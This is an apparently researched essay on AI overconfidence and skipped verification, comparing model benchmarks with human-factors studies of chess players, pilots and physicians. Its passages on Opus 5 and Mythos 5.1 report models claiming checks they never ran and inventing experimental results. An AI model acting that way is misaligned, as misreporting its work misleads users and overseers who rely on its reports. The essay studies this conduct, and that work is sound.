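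AbstentionBench tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Training for written reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average compared with similar models without it. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models get the most practice. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often but didn't solve the problem.

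Grading probably contributes to this. The problems in reasoning training nearly always have a solution, and the model is rewarded for finding it, so it learns to expect complete problems. That expectation is usually correct in training, but it can lead the model to make up a number when a problem leaves one out.

The result is some of the clearest evidence that a kind of training that makes models more capable can also make them less careful. But the evidence is dated, because the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the swings on AA-Omniscience show that a developer can greatly change a model's willingness to decline within a year. The two tests also require different abilities. A model must know the limits of its memory to decline a question about an obscure fact, but it only has to read the problem closely to notice a missing number.

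### Doubts that don't reach the answer

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may have no sign that anything is wrong, or it may have a sign and answer anyway. These two cases need different remedies, because in the second the model only has to act on the sign it already has.

A model's reasoning text sometimes shows whether it knew it might be wrong. Anthropic used Claude models to review summaries of about 1.5 million attempts at tasks from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was a final answer more confident than the reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. In one attempt, Opus 5 had to work out how a flat pattern would fold into a cube. Its reasoning amounted to recalling that the answer to this classic puzzle is commonly B and deciding to go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges,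 as if it had examined every option.

In another attempt, Opus 5 skipped the check entirely. It wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." and then submitted a program it had never run. Anthropic doesn't report how common such attempts were, and a model can behave differently in training than it does once finished.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release also complained that it made unsupported claims and later withdrew them, often theatrically. The withdrawals suggest that Opus 5 could recognize a mistake once something made it look again. Some of the same users saw it repeatedly recheck answers it had already verified, so it was checking in the wrong places rather than simply too little. When Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of Anthropic's assessment, it objected that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Anthropic revised the text and plans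 new measures of overconfidence.

Researchers can also look for doubt that doesn't appear in a model's written output. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. The classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), found that the internal signal of whether an answer is correct is strongest at the words that contain the answer. For some questions, a model usually answered incorrectly, but a classifier could pick out the right answer from the model's own attempts.

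Reasoning models have a similar internal signal while they work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether each intermediate answer was correct. When they stopped the model as soon as the classifier was confident enough, it used 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Without this intervention, the model kept rechecking answers after its internal activity indicated they were correct. Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' internal activity and their decisions about using tools.

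Researchers train these classifiers on examples labelled right and wrong, which gives them an advantage over the models they read. The classifiers therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model could easily use it. Orgad and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on one kind of task often worked poorly on another. That is a problem in shifted cases, where both the model and the classifier would be relying on training that no longer applies.

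Anthropic's translations of internal activity into words don't depend on labelled answers, though they can be wrong in other ways. In a session with an early version of Mythos 5.1, a user wanted a better computer opponent for a browser game. The model wrote two and reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively", but it had no way to run anything. Anthropic translated the internal activity at that point in the text as inventing the story of an experiment. In other sessions, the activity indicated that some caveat mattered, but the model left it out of its reply. Anthropic chose these sessions because its monitoring had already flagged them, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model suppresses a doubt.

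*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how confidence can arise without knowledge in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. By default, part of the model's internal activity pushes it to decline questions about people, but a familiar name suppresses that push. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a celebrated paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

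The researchers also produced the error deliberately. When they strengthened the activity associated with familiar names, Haiku stopped declining a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and made up an answer. Familiarity caused the confidence, whether or not Haiku knew the fact. The same mechanism would fit GPT-4o-mini's failure to open pages about subjects it recognized, and it could make an agent confident about `-n` in a program it has never seen. Nobody has yet traced this mechanism in an agent deciding whether to check.

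## Why do skilled people skip checks?

Familiarity also makes people overconfident. Psychologists have studied this for decades, often as part of human factors research, which examines how people operate aircraft, power stations and other complex systems.

In the 1980s the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels. At the skill-based level, people act with hardly any attention, as an experienced driver does when changing gear. At the rule-based level, they recognize a type of situation and apply a rule they have learned for it. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so they reason from what they know about how the system works. An administrator who has used `-n` for trial runs in a dozen programs will apply that rule to `tidyup`. A beginner who has never seen the option has to open the help page because they have nothing to guess from, not necessarily because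 they are more careful.

The psychologist James Reason built on these levels in his book *Human Error* (1990). When experienced people make a mistake in routine work, they often do something that would have been right in a more common situation. Reason called these errors "strong but wrong" because the habit is strong from long success but wrong for the case at hand. They are hard to notice as they happen because the person is doing what normally works. The first exception to a well-tried rule is especially dangerous because the person hasn't yet learned that the rule can fail.

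A warning horn in some airliners shows how this can happen. Pilots hear it in tests before every flight as the signal that the aircraft isn't set up for take-off, but in the air it means the cabin is losing pressure. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how a crew could forget the second meaning and pass out from lack of oxygen. Much the same thing happened on a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its planned route until the fuel ran out.

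Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, was more interested in why nobody checks the wrong guess. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), short for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off", he argued that people seldom have time to be as thorough as their instructions require. Instead, they judge that something looks fine, that it is normally all right, or that a colleague will check it later. Hollnagel stressed that these shortcuts produce successes as well as failures. A shortcut that an investigator condemns after an accident may have saved time and done no harm on many earlier days. His argument is close to the rule for when a check is worthwhile, with time as the main component of c.

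All three accounts allow for two causes that are easy to confuse. Expertise improves a person's guesses, so p really is high. A long run without errors also makes checking feel pointless, whether or not the person's guesses have improved. The administrator's clean record with `-n` is some evidence that p is high, but less than it seems. With the earlier figures, reading the help page is worthwhile only if more than about 2.2% of such guesses are wrong. If the error rate were exactly 2.2%, a run of 135 right guesses would still happen about 5% of the time. For a company's only backups, it would take a run of about 13,500 right guesses to give equally strong evidence that checking isn't worthwhile.

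### A familiar move that hides a better one

Chess helps isolate expertise because players have ratings and some positions have a provably better move. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and think aloud, with no time limit.

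Every player saw the smothered mate first. They all then looked for a shorter win, but most of those below Grand Master didn't find the one that took three moves. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every player who had missed the three-move win found it. They already had the knowledge they needed, but the familiar solution had kept them from using it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

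The table also covers a second experiment, in which the researchers simply asked other players for the best move in four more positions. The predictions come from twelve other experts who had seen both solutions. The second experiment groups Grand Masters and International Masters together.

| Players, strongest first | Found the shorter win | Predicted | Found the best move, four positions | Predicted |
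|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 100% | not reported | 92% | 97% |
| International Masters | 50% | 86% | 92% | 97% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% | 69% | 89% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 59% | 35% | 73% |

The groups were small, and the 18% is only two Masters, but the effect was large. International Masters found the short win about as often with the smothered mate on the board (50%) as much weaker club players did without it (63%). Other experts badly underestimated the problem, and one said that no Master would miss the shorter solution.

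These players all kept looking after they had found an answer, so none of them skipped the check. Those who missed the shorter win searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as those who found it. In terms of the earlier rule, the familiar solution lowered d, the chance that a check catches the mistake.

The same researchers tracked players' eyes in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). Players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. Their search was much narrower than they realized, rather like Claude's search for one kind of error in the release case.

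Still, the chess results give little support to the idea that the best guessers are the easiest to trap. On three of the four positions in the second experiment, some players saw the best move immediately. Among those who didn't, the strongest group later found it in 11 of 12 cases, the Masters in 13 of 24 and the Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. More skilled players had better first ideas and were also better at finding the best move when they looked again. These results are weaker evidence of how often experts look again unprompted, since the first experiment's instructions asked for the shortest win and, as Bilalić and colleagues note, the setting probably made players suspicious.

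The stakes were also low, because a smothered mate wins just as surely as a shorter mate. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A chess player can see on the board that a familiar move is bad, but an administrator can't see from the command line that `-n` means something different in `tidyup`.

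Experts can also apply an exception too widely. Bilalić and colleagues gave twelve chess players three positions from a line of play they specialized in. A standard plan worked in the first position, and a well-known detail ruled it out in the second. The third kept that detail but had other changes that made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters chose the plan, and the other seven players missed it. Most of the players had mentioned the plan and then rejected it.

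A mental set doesn't require expertise or years of practice, however. In an experiment that Bilalić and colleagues recount, Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. More than 80% of them then used that method on puzzles that had a shorter solution. When he gave them an easy puzzle that the method couldn't solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't done the first five puzzles.

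### Confidence that hardly drops on hard cases

The chess players were told to look for the best answer, but a physician usually has to decide whether a diagnosis needs another test. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes an experiment in which Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed each case and rated their confidence in the diagnosis. The researchers also recorded which further tests, consultations or reference materials the physicians wanted.

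The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and only 6% of the harder ones. Their error rate roughly doubled, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests, as they would if they followed the rule for checking but used their confidence in place of p. On harder cases, the physicians asked for more reference materials, but according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, they mostly didn't seek more resources such as tests or consultations.

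The experiment shows that trained people can fail to notice when they are no longer guessing well. It doesn't show that better doctors order fewer tests, because it varied the difficulty of the cases rather than the skill of the physicians. The cases were also written, with no patient at risk, and a pair of cases that nearly every physician gets wrong can't represent ordinary practice.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses a puzzle by Shane Frederick that was given to students at more and less selective universities. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. Adding up the prices takes seconds and shows that this is wrong, since the total would be $1.20. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard still gave a wrong intuitive answer,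 as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Many very able people skipped an easy check, but if admission to a selective university is a rough sign of ability, the more able groups made the mistake less often. These results don't show whether those groups checked more or had a better first idea.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

Airlines make many checks compulsory, so an observer in the cockpit can see when pilots skip one. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an experienced airline pilot, sat behind the crew and tried to record every departure from procedure, including any that were minor or justified.

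He recorded 899 of them, about 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 monitoring. In 113 cases, pilots omitted a required verification, such as comparing their altimeters after resetting them. In others, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it. The pilots were still performing skillfully. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that fewer than 1% of the opportunities for error led to one.

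Crews corrected 18% of the deviations and only one of the 113 omitted verifications. On the 31 flights for which the researchers traced consequences, 89% of deviations had no discernible effect, and about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or an incorrect setting.

Dismukes and Berman think this harmlessness is part of the problem. The item a pilot is supposed to verify is almost always set correctly, so skipping the verification almost never has a consequence, and the habit of verifying can decay without the pilot noticing. If an item is set wrongly once in 1,000 flights, a pilot who has skipped its verification 500 times has about a 61% chance of having missed no errors. A pilot may also look at a switch and "see" the expected position because it has been right so many times. Dismukes and Berman call such explanations somewhat speculative, since an observer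 can't see why a pilot didn't look.

Experience made no clear difference in their data. Pilots in their first year in a given seat and type of aircraft made about as many deviations as the others. If expertise caused pilots to skip checks, the newer ones should have skipped fewer. But these airlines hired only pilots with substantial experience, so the newer pilots were already experts too. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found 75 reports of pilots' memory errors in a random sample of 1,299 safety reports. They similarly attribute such errors to the way memory works in routine tasks rather than to a lack of expertise.

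A reliable machine can also make a person's check feel redundant. A pilot has to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and an automatic chime gives the same alert shortly afterwards. Dismukes and Berman estimate that about a third of the time, pilots made the call only after the chime or not at all. The chime nearly always works, but the pilot's call matters most when someone has set the automation wrongly, because then the chime won't sound.

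Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced this kind of complacency in an experiment. Operators had to detect failures in an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, operators of the constant-reliability system were substantially worse at detecting failures. Twenty minutes is too short to become an expert, so the difference came from how predictably the automation behaved. Complacency appeared only when other work competed for the operators' attention, which amounts to a higher c in the earlier rule. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well under both conditions.

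People searching for rare objects face a simpler version of the same problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarizes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people looked for targets in simulated baggage scans. When the share of scans containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets people missed quadrupled. At 1%, someone who answers "nothing there" without looking is right 99% of the time, up from 50%, without having become any better at spotting targets.

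In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Some of this gap may be due to lack of practice, since players seldom saw the rarest items. But professional training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare items. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

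The reason people miss rare targets is less settled. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare and can often correct their misses if given the chance, which looks like a trade of thoroughness for speed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. In that study, 60 people each searched for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else.

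People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this explained most of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but not clearly on the far more common displays without one, even though the researchers had expected long runs of those displays to make minds wander.

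### When an expert's shortcut deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions worked. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one course of action. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and otherwise went ahead. Their apparent hunches therefore included a quick mental check. In another example, intensive care nurses could recognize dangerous infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

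Although they started from different views, the two agreed on when to trust such judgments. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Fires and sick infants give warning signs that people can learn with experience. Long-term political events lack such signs, and Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted them no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

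Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling each patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. These regular checks made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

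A person can also be an expert in one task and have very little expertise in a closely related one. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices but poor at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people can tell from their own confidence which tasks they are skilled at. Experts are better at noticing that a situation is odd. Physicians, for instance, sometimes recognize that a case fits no familiar pattern and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But this skill doesn't protect experts when an unusual case looks ordinary.

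Some professions seem to teach people where their expertise ends. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist giving opinions outside their field. He and Kahneman link this to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

### Which explanations could apply to AI models

None of these experiments involved an AI model, so at most they suggest what to look for in one. Boredom and fatigue are the easiest explanations to rule out for models, because a model's weights are the same on its thousandth search as on its first. If Dewis and colleagues are right, much of the human tendency to miss rare targets has a cause that models lack. Models' failures in long sessions may resemble fatigue, but they must have another cause, perhaps the growing amount of text the model has to take into account.

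Divided attention doesn't apply neatly to models either. The operators in Parasuraman's experiment had several things to watch at once, whereas a model can read a help page without anything else in the session going wrong meanwhile. A token limit creates a milder version of the conflict, because tokens used to check one thing can't be used for another.

Pressure for speed has a much closer counterpart in models. Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines may give pilots conflicting messages, to be slow and deliberate but also to respond quickly to time pressure. A developer can give a model the same mixed message by instructing it to be careful while rewarding short answers in training. There is some direct evidence from models, since Deng and colleagues found that a bonus for brevity reduced signs of reconsideration on easy problems. This finding supports Hollnagel's account better than any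 analogy between models and pilots could.

The effect of a long run without errors depends on when it happens. A pilot's habit of checking can weaken over years of uneventful flights. A finished model doesn't learn this way, so running `tidyup -n` unchecked without a problem on Monday can't by itself make it more careless in a fresh session on Tuesday. But training that penalizes each check could weaken the model's habit of checking. A run of successes might also matter within one session, since the model can read its earlier steps.

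Researchers could separate that last possibility from good guessing by giving an agent 30 unfamiliar commands in one session and having it read the help page for each. For half of the agents, the pages would always confirm the obvious meaning, and for the others they would occasionally contradict it. Each agent would then receive one more command, with either a familiar-looking option or a meaningless one, and could skip its help page. If checking dropped after an unbroken run of confirmations even for the meaningless option, that would suggest something like complacency, whereas a drop only for the familiar-looking option would suggest that agents skipped the page because they had a good guess.

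Feedback is harder to compare between models and professionals. When trained on automatically graded problems, a model gets prompt and unambiguous feedback, often better than professionals get. But the feedback covers only what the grader measures. A grader that scores only the final answer gives the model no signal that an unsupported sentence in the summary was a mistake. A grader that rewards confident wording could even confirm a bad habit each time, as the unwashed hands did for the physician. Models could also plausibly have expertise with invisible limits. The uneven strengths that METR found in Mythos 5.1 resemble those of auditors and forecasters.

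Rank might also have an equivalent in AI models. First officers pointed out 12% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains pointed out 28% of those that first officers made. Dismukes and Berman couldn't determine whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were more reluctant to speak up. A model in Anthropic's command-line test is in a slightly similar position, since a teammate has given it the wrong command. But a model that runs the command may be treating the teammate's example as good evidence, without anything like deference to a superior.

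Like the chess players who showed the Einstellung effect, Claude 3.5 Haiku became confident when something was familiar, in this case a name. But the players overlooked a better move they knew, while Haiku had no right answer to overlook when it made up facts about an invented person. A model would match the effect more closely if it found an unusual solution when the usual one was impossible, then missed it when the usual one was available. *What happens when the familiar pattern stops holding?* covers tests with familiar patterns.

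The human studies give mixed evidence on how greater capability affects checking. Stronger chess players were better at escaping the familiar solution, while pilots newer to their aircraft skipped checks about as often as their colleagues. Professionals usually gain skill and accumulate uneventful days at the same time, so it is hard to know which changes how they check. If capability in a model works like a higher chess rating, stronger models should benefit more from checking. If it mainly brings a longer run of training tasks on which checking made no difference, they may check less often.

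## What happens when the familiar pattern stops holding?

In the invented comparison, the stronger model delivered six times as many errors in shifted cases, assuming that neither model detected the change. Researchers can measure how often real models detect such changes by pairing a familiar question with a near copy for which the usual answer is wrong, then comparing accuracy on the two.

### A dog with five legs

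Suppose a researcher shows a model a picture of a dog and asks how many legs the dog has. The model may answer "four" because it counted or because dogs have four legs, and the answer doesn't reveal which. If the researcher adds a fifth leg to the picture, only counting leads to the right answer.

If a model counts the legs in a share q of the pictures, with accuracy a, and answers "four" from memory for the rest, it will be right on qa + (1 − q) of the ordinary dogs and qa of the five-legged ones. The difference, 1 − q, is the share of pictures it answered from memory. A model that scores 98% on ordinary dogs and 38% on five-legged ones would have answered from memory 60% of the time.

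This estimate assumes that an extra leg doesn't make counting harder. The wrong answers provide a second test, because a model that counts badly should sometimes answer "three" or "six", while a model that relies on memory will answer "four".

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs in pictures of 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. The models made no mistakes on ordinary pictures. On the altered ones they were right 2% of the time, and 94% of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time.

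Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. Across all their tasks, the models averaged 17% accuracy and gave the usual answer 76% of the time. One task used grids the researchers invented, in which the number of marks per cell rose regularly towards the centre except in one cell. The models couldn't have memorized these grids, yet 43% of their answers for that cell matched the surrounding pattern. A pattern in the input can evidently mislead a model, just as a memorized one can.

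At least one model had the information it needed to do better. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model did no better than chance, because it answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language part overrode what the image part had detected.

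### Looking again at the picture

The models in these tests could check their answers by looking at the picture again. When Vo and colleagues told them to double-check, average accuracy rose only from 17% to 20%. Two of the models, when asked how confident they were, averaged 91% confidence but got 18% of their answers right.

A version of o4-mini that could zoom in on images and crop them comes closer to showing a skipped check. It used these tools on about 30% of questions and averaged 52% accuracy when it did, compared with 25% overall, although it may have used them on the questions where they helped most. On logos, it used the tools only 11% of the time and was right in 69% of those cases, so it probably skipped many useful checks. On animals, it used them 40% of the time but was right in only 8% of those cases. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, d was very low for the animal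 questions, and checking more often in the same way would have helped little.

Some much smaller models had a better way of checking. Moondream-2B, which has only two billion weights, has a counting function that marks the position of every object it counts. It was right on 74% of the altered animals. Two larger models, both called Molmo, can also mark objects but don't do so automatically. They marked objects 39% of the time when the prompt began "How many" and 63% of the time when it was an instruction to count. Their accuracy was 29% with the first wording and 45% with the second. These models could do the task, but a small change in wording affected whether they used the method that worked.

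### Medical questions without the usual answer

Researchers can alter a written question in the same way. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical questions ("Reassurance", in one case) with "None of the other answers". Nothing about the patient changed, so a model that had worked out the right answer should have noticed that it was missing. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 questions.

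| Model | Right on the original questions | Right on the altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

All six models in the study did worse on the altered questions, but the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined the least. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models are easier to fool. None of the models could look anything up, but all were instructed to write out their reasoning, so they could have checked each remaining option against the symptoms.

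The drop probably overstates how much the models relied on memory. Recognizing a right answer is easier than ruling out every wrong one, and Bedi and colleagues didn't test how much physicians' accuracy would fall. Models may also handle this kind of option badly in general, as Kadavath and colleagues' calibration results suggest.

### Conditions that a model reads and then overrides

A model can also mention the unusual detail and still solve the familiar problem. In a famous puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle to make the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and calculated the usual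 sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

Jang and colleagues wrote 164 such problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 based on classic puzzles. To separate misreading a changed condition from overriding it, they had another model judge whether the early part of each solution showed an understanding of the condition. Among the attempts that did, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 59% right on altered problems from the AIME contest, and QwQ-32B, a related reasoning model, got 49% right. On altered problems from MATH500, the figures were 56% and 48%.

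The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may be partly due to chance. But QwQ-32B interpreted the changed condition correctly at least as often as the other model, so misreading it doesn't explain the lower score. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the models' reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy fell sharply only once about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. In reasoning models, the share of these paragraphs tended to grow as the reasoning got longer.

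Vo and colleagues saw similar resistance. They gave two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, improved from 10% to 61% accuracy. The reasoning model o4-mini improved from almost zero to 8%, and some of its responses expressed doubt that the labels were correct.

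Reasoning training therefore seems to help with the medical questions and may hurt with the altered puzzles. In the puzzles, a model could check its answer by rereading the question. Some models effectively did this, since they restated the condition, but they concluded that the question was wrong rather than their expectation. Telling such a model to check more often may not help unless it also gives more weight to what it finds.

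### Does a larger model have a stronger prior?

The idea that larger models rely more on what they have memorized is older than reasoning models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks that language models do worse on as they grow. The organizers tested models whose training computation differed by a factor of about 100,000, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries.

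They classed four of the winning tasks as "strong prior" tasks, in which the prompt conflicts with text that the model has learned:

- repeating a sentence exactly, including its typing errors
- finishing a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but must end differently
- using a new definition of a common symbol, such as π standing for 462
- obeying an instruction to ignore any later instructions in the text

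People found these tasks easy and agreed with the expected answer in every example the organizers sampled. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from training text and so follow that text more strongly when the prompt contradicts it. On the first task, small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. All the information the models needed was in the prompt, so they had no separate check to make.

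A trend among small models is a poor guide to what stronger ones will do. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes tasks on which performance fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest ones, though on many of these tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. On four others, performance kept falling with size under the standard test conditions. McKenzie and colleagues also found that performance on the task about ignoring later instructions improved with size at first and then declined.

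The picture tests give a newer comparison. The table shows average results on all of Vo and colleagues' altered images.

| Model | Right | Gave the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12% | 59% |
| Pixtral-Large, 124 billion weights | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 57% |

In both open families, the larger model gave the usual answer more often, but the two models' accuracy differed only slightly. The smaller models made other mistakes instead, perhaps because they had learned the usual answer less well. They didn't look much more carefully at the pictures. GPT-5 did better than the earlier OpenAI models, mainly because it counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time. It was still right only 5% of the time on animals with an extra leg.

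### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for current models. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

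GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest, was right 68.7% of the time. The gap was much wider on a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family. Astra achieved this for 92.4% of families and Flash-Lite for 18.6%. Within each company, stronger models were generally more reliable, with a few exceptions such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which beat the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

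The models did about equally well on the originals and these variants, which aren't traps like the five-legged dog. Kelly and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons for the wrong answers, and found that in 8% of them the tested model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Those errors made up less than 1% of all answers, on questions the researchers had chosen because earlier models sometimes failed them.

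The share of errors caused by familiar patterns could be higher, because Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and that group could include a model saying a five-legged dog has four legs. People also fall for false premises. When one candidate question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

The models had no tools, so they could check an answer only by rereading the question or looking at the picture again. Written reasoning gave them more room to do this, and it helped mostly with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Stronger models do better on this test overall, so it doesn't support the idea that capability makes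 easy questions harder. But the test doesn't measure whether models with tools would use them on questions that look easy.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Fewer errors may not mean safer errors if the remaining ones are harder to catch. A random mistake often disappears when someone asks the model again, while a systematic one comes back each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error into parts:

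error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If a model always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias. If it picks a different option each time, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "incoherence", so low incoherence means the errors are mostly systematic.

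Researchers asked Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, the same general-knowledge questions at least 30 times each. They used the length of the largest model's reasoning as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more systematic on easy questions, but tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

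Kelly and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of newer models. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how likely a model is to fail three more times in a row after one failure. Refusals and unfinished answers count as failures.

| Model | Fails on one try | Fails on all four tries | Chance of three more failures after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 94% |
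| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

Almost all of the best model's errors are systematic, compared with only about half of the weakest model's. There is little trend between these extremes, since GPT-6.2 Sol was more accurate than Claude Fable 5.2 but less consistent in its errors. At low effort, Astra failed 5.1% of the time on a single try and 2.1% of the time on all four tries. Extra reasoning apparently removed the errors that another try would have fixed and left those that persisted across tries.

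Suppose a company runs five copies of a model that is wrong 2% of the time and accepts the majority's answer. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 13,000 questions. If the errors are systematic, all five copies are wrong on the same 2% of questions, and their agreement looks reassuring. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

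Using models from different companies may not fully solve this. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, and the other three questions combined accounted for 11. The researchers had reviewed the family by hand and found no ambiguity. A developer who tests the right question will find a systematic error at once, but the developer has to think of that question, and a familiar-looking one may not seem worth testing.

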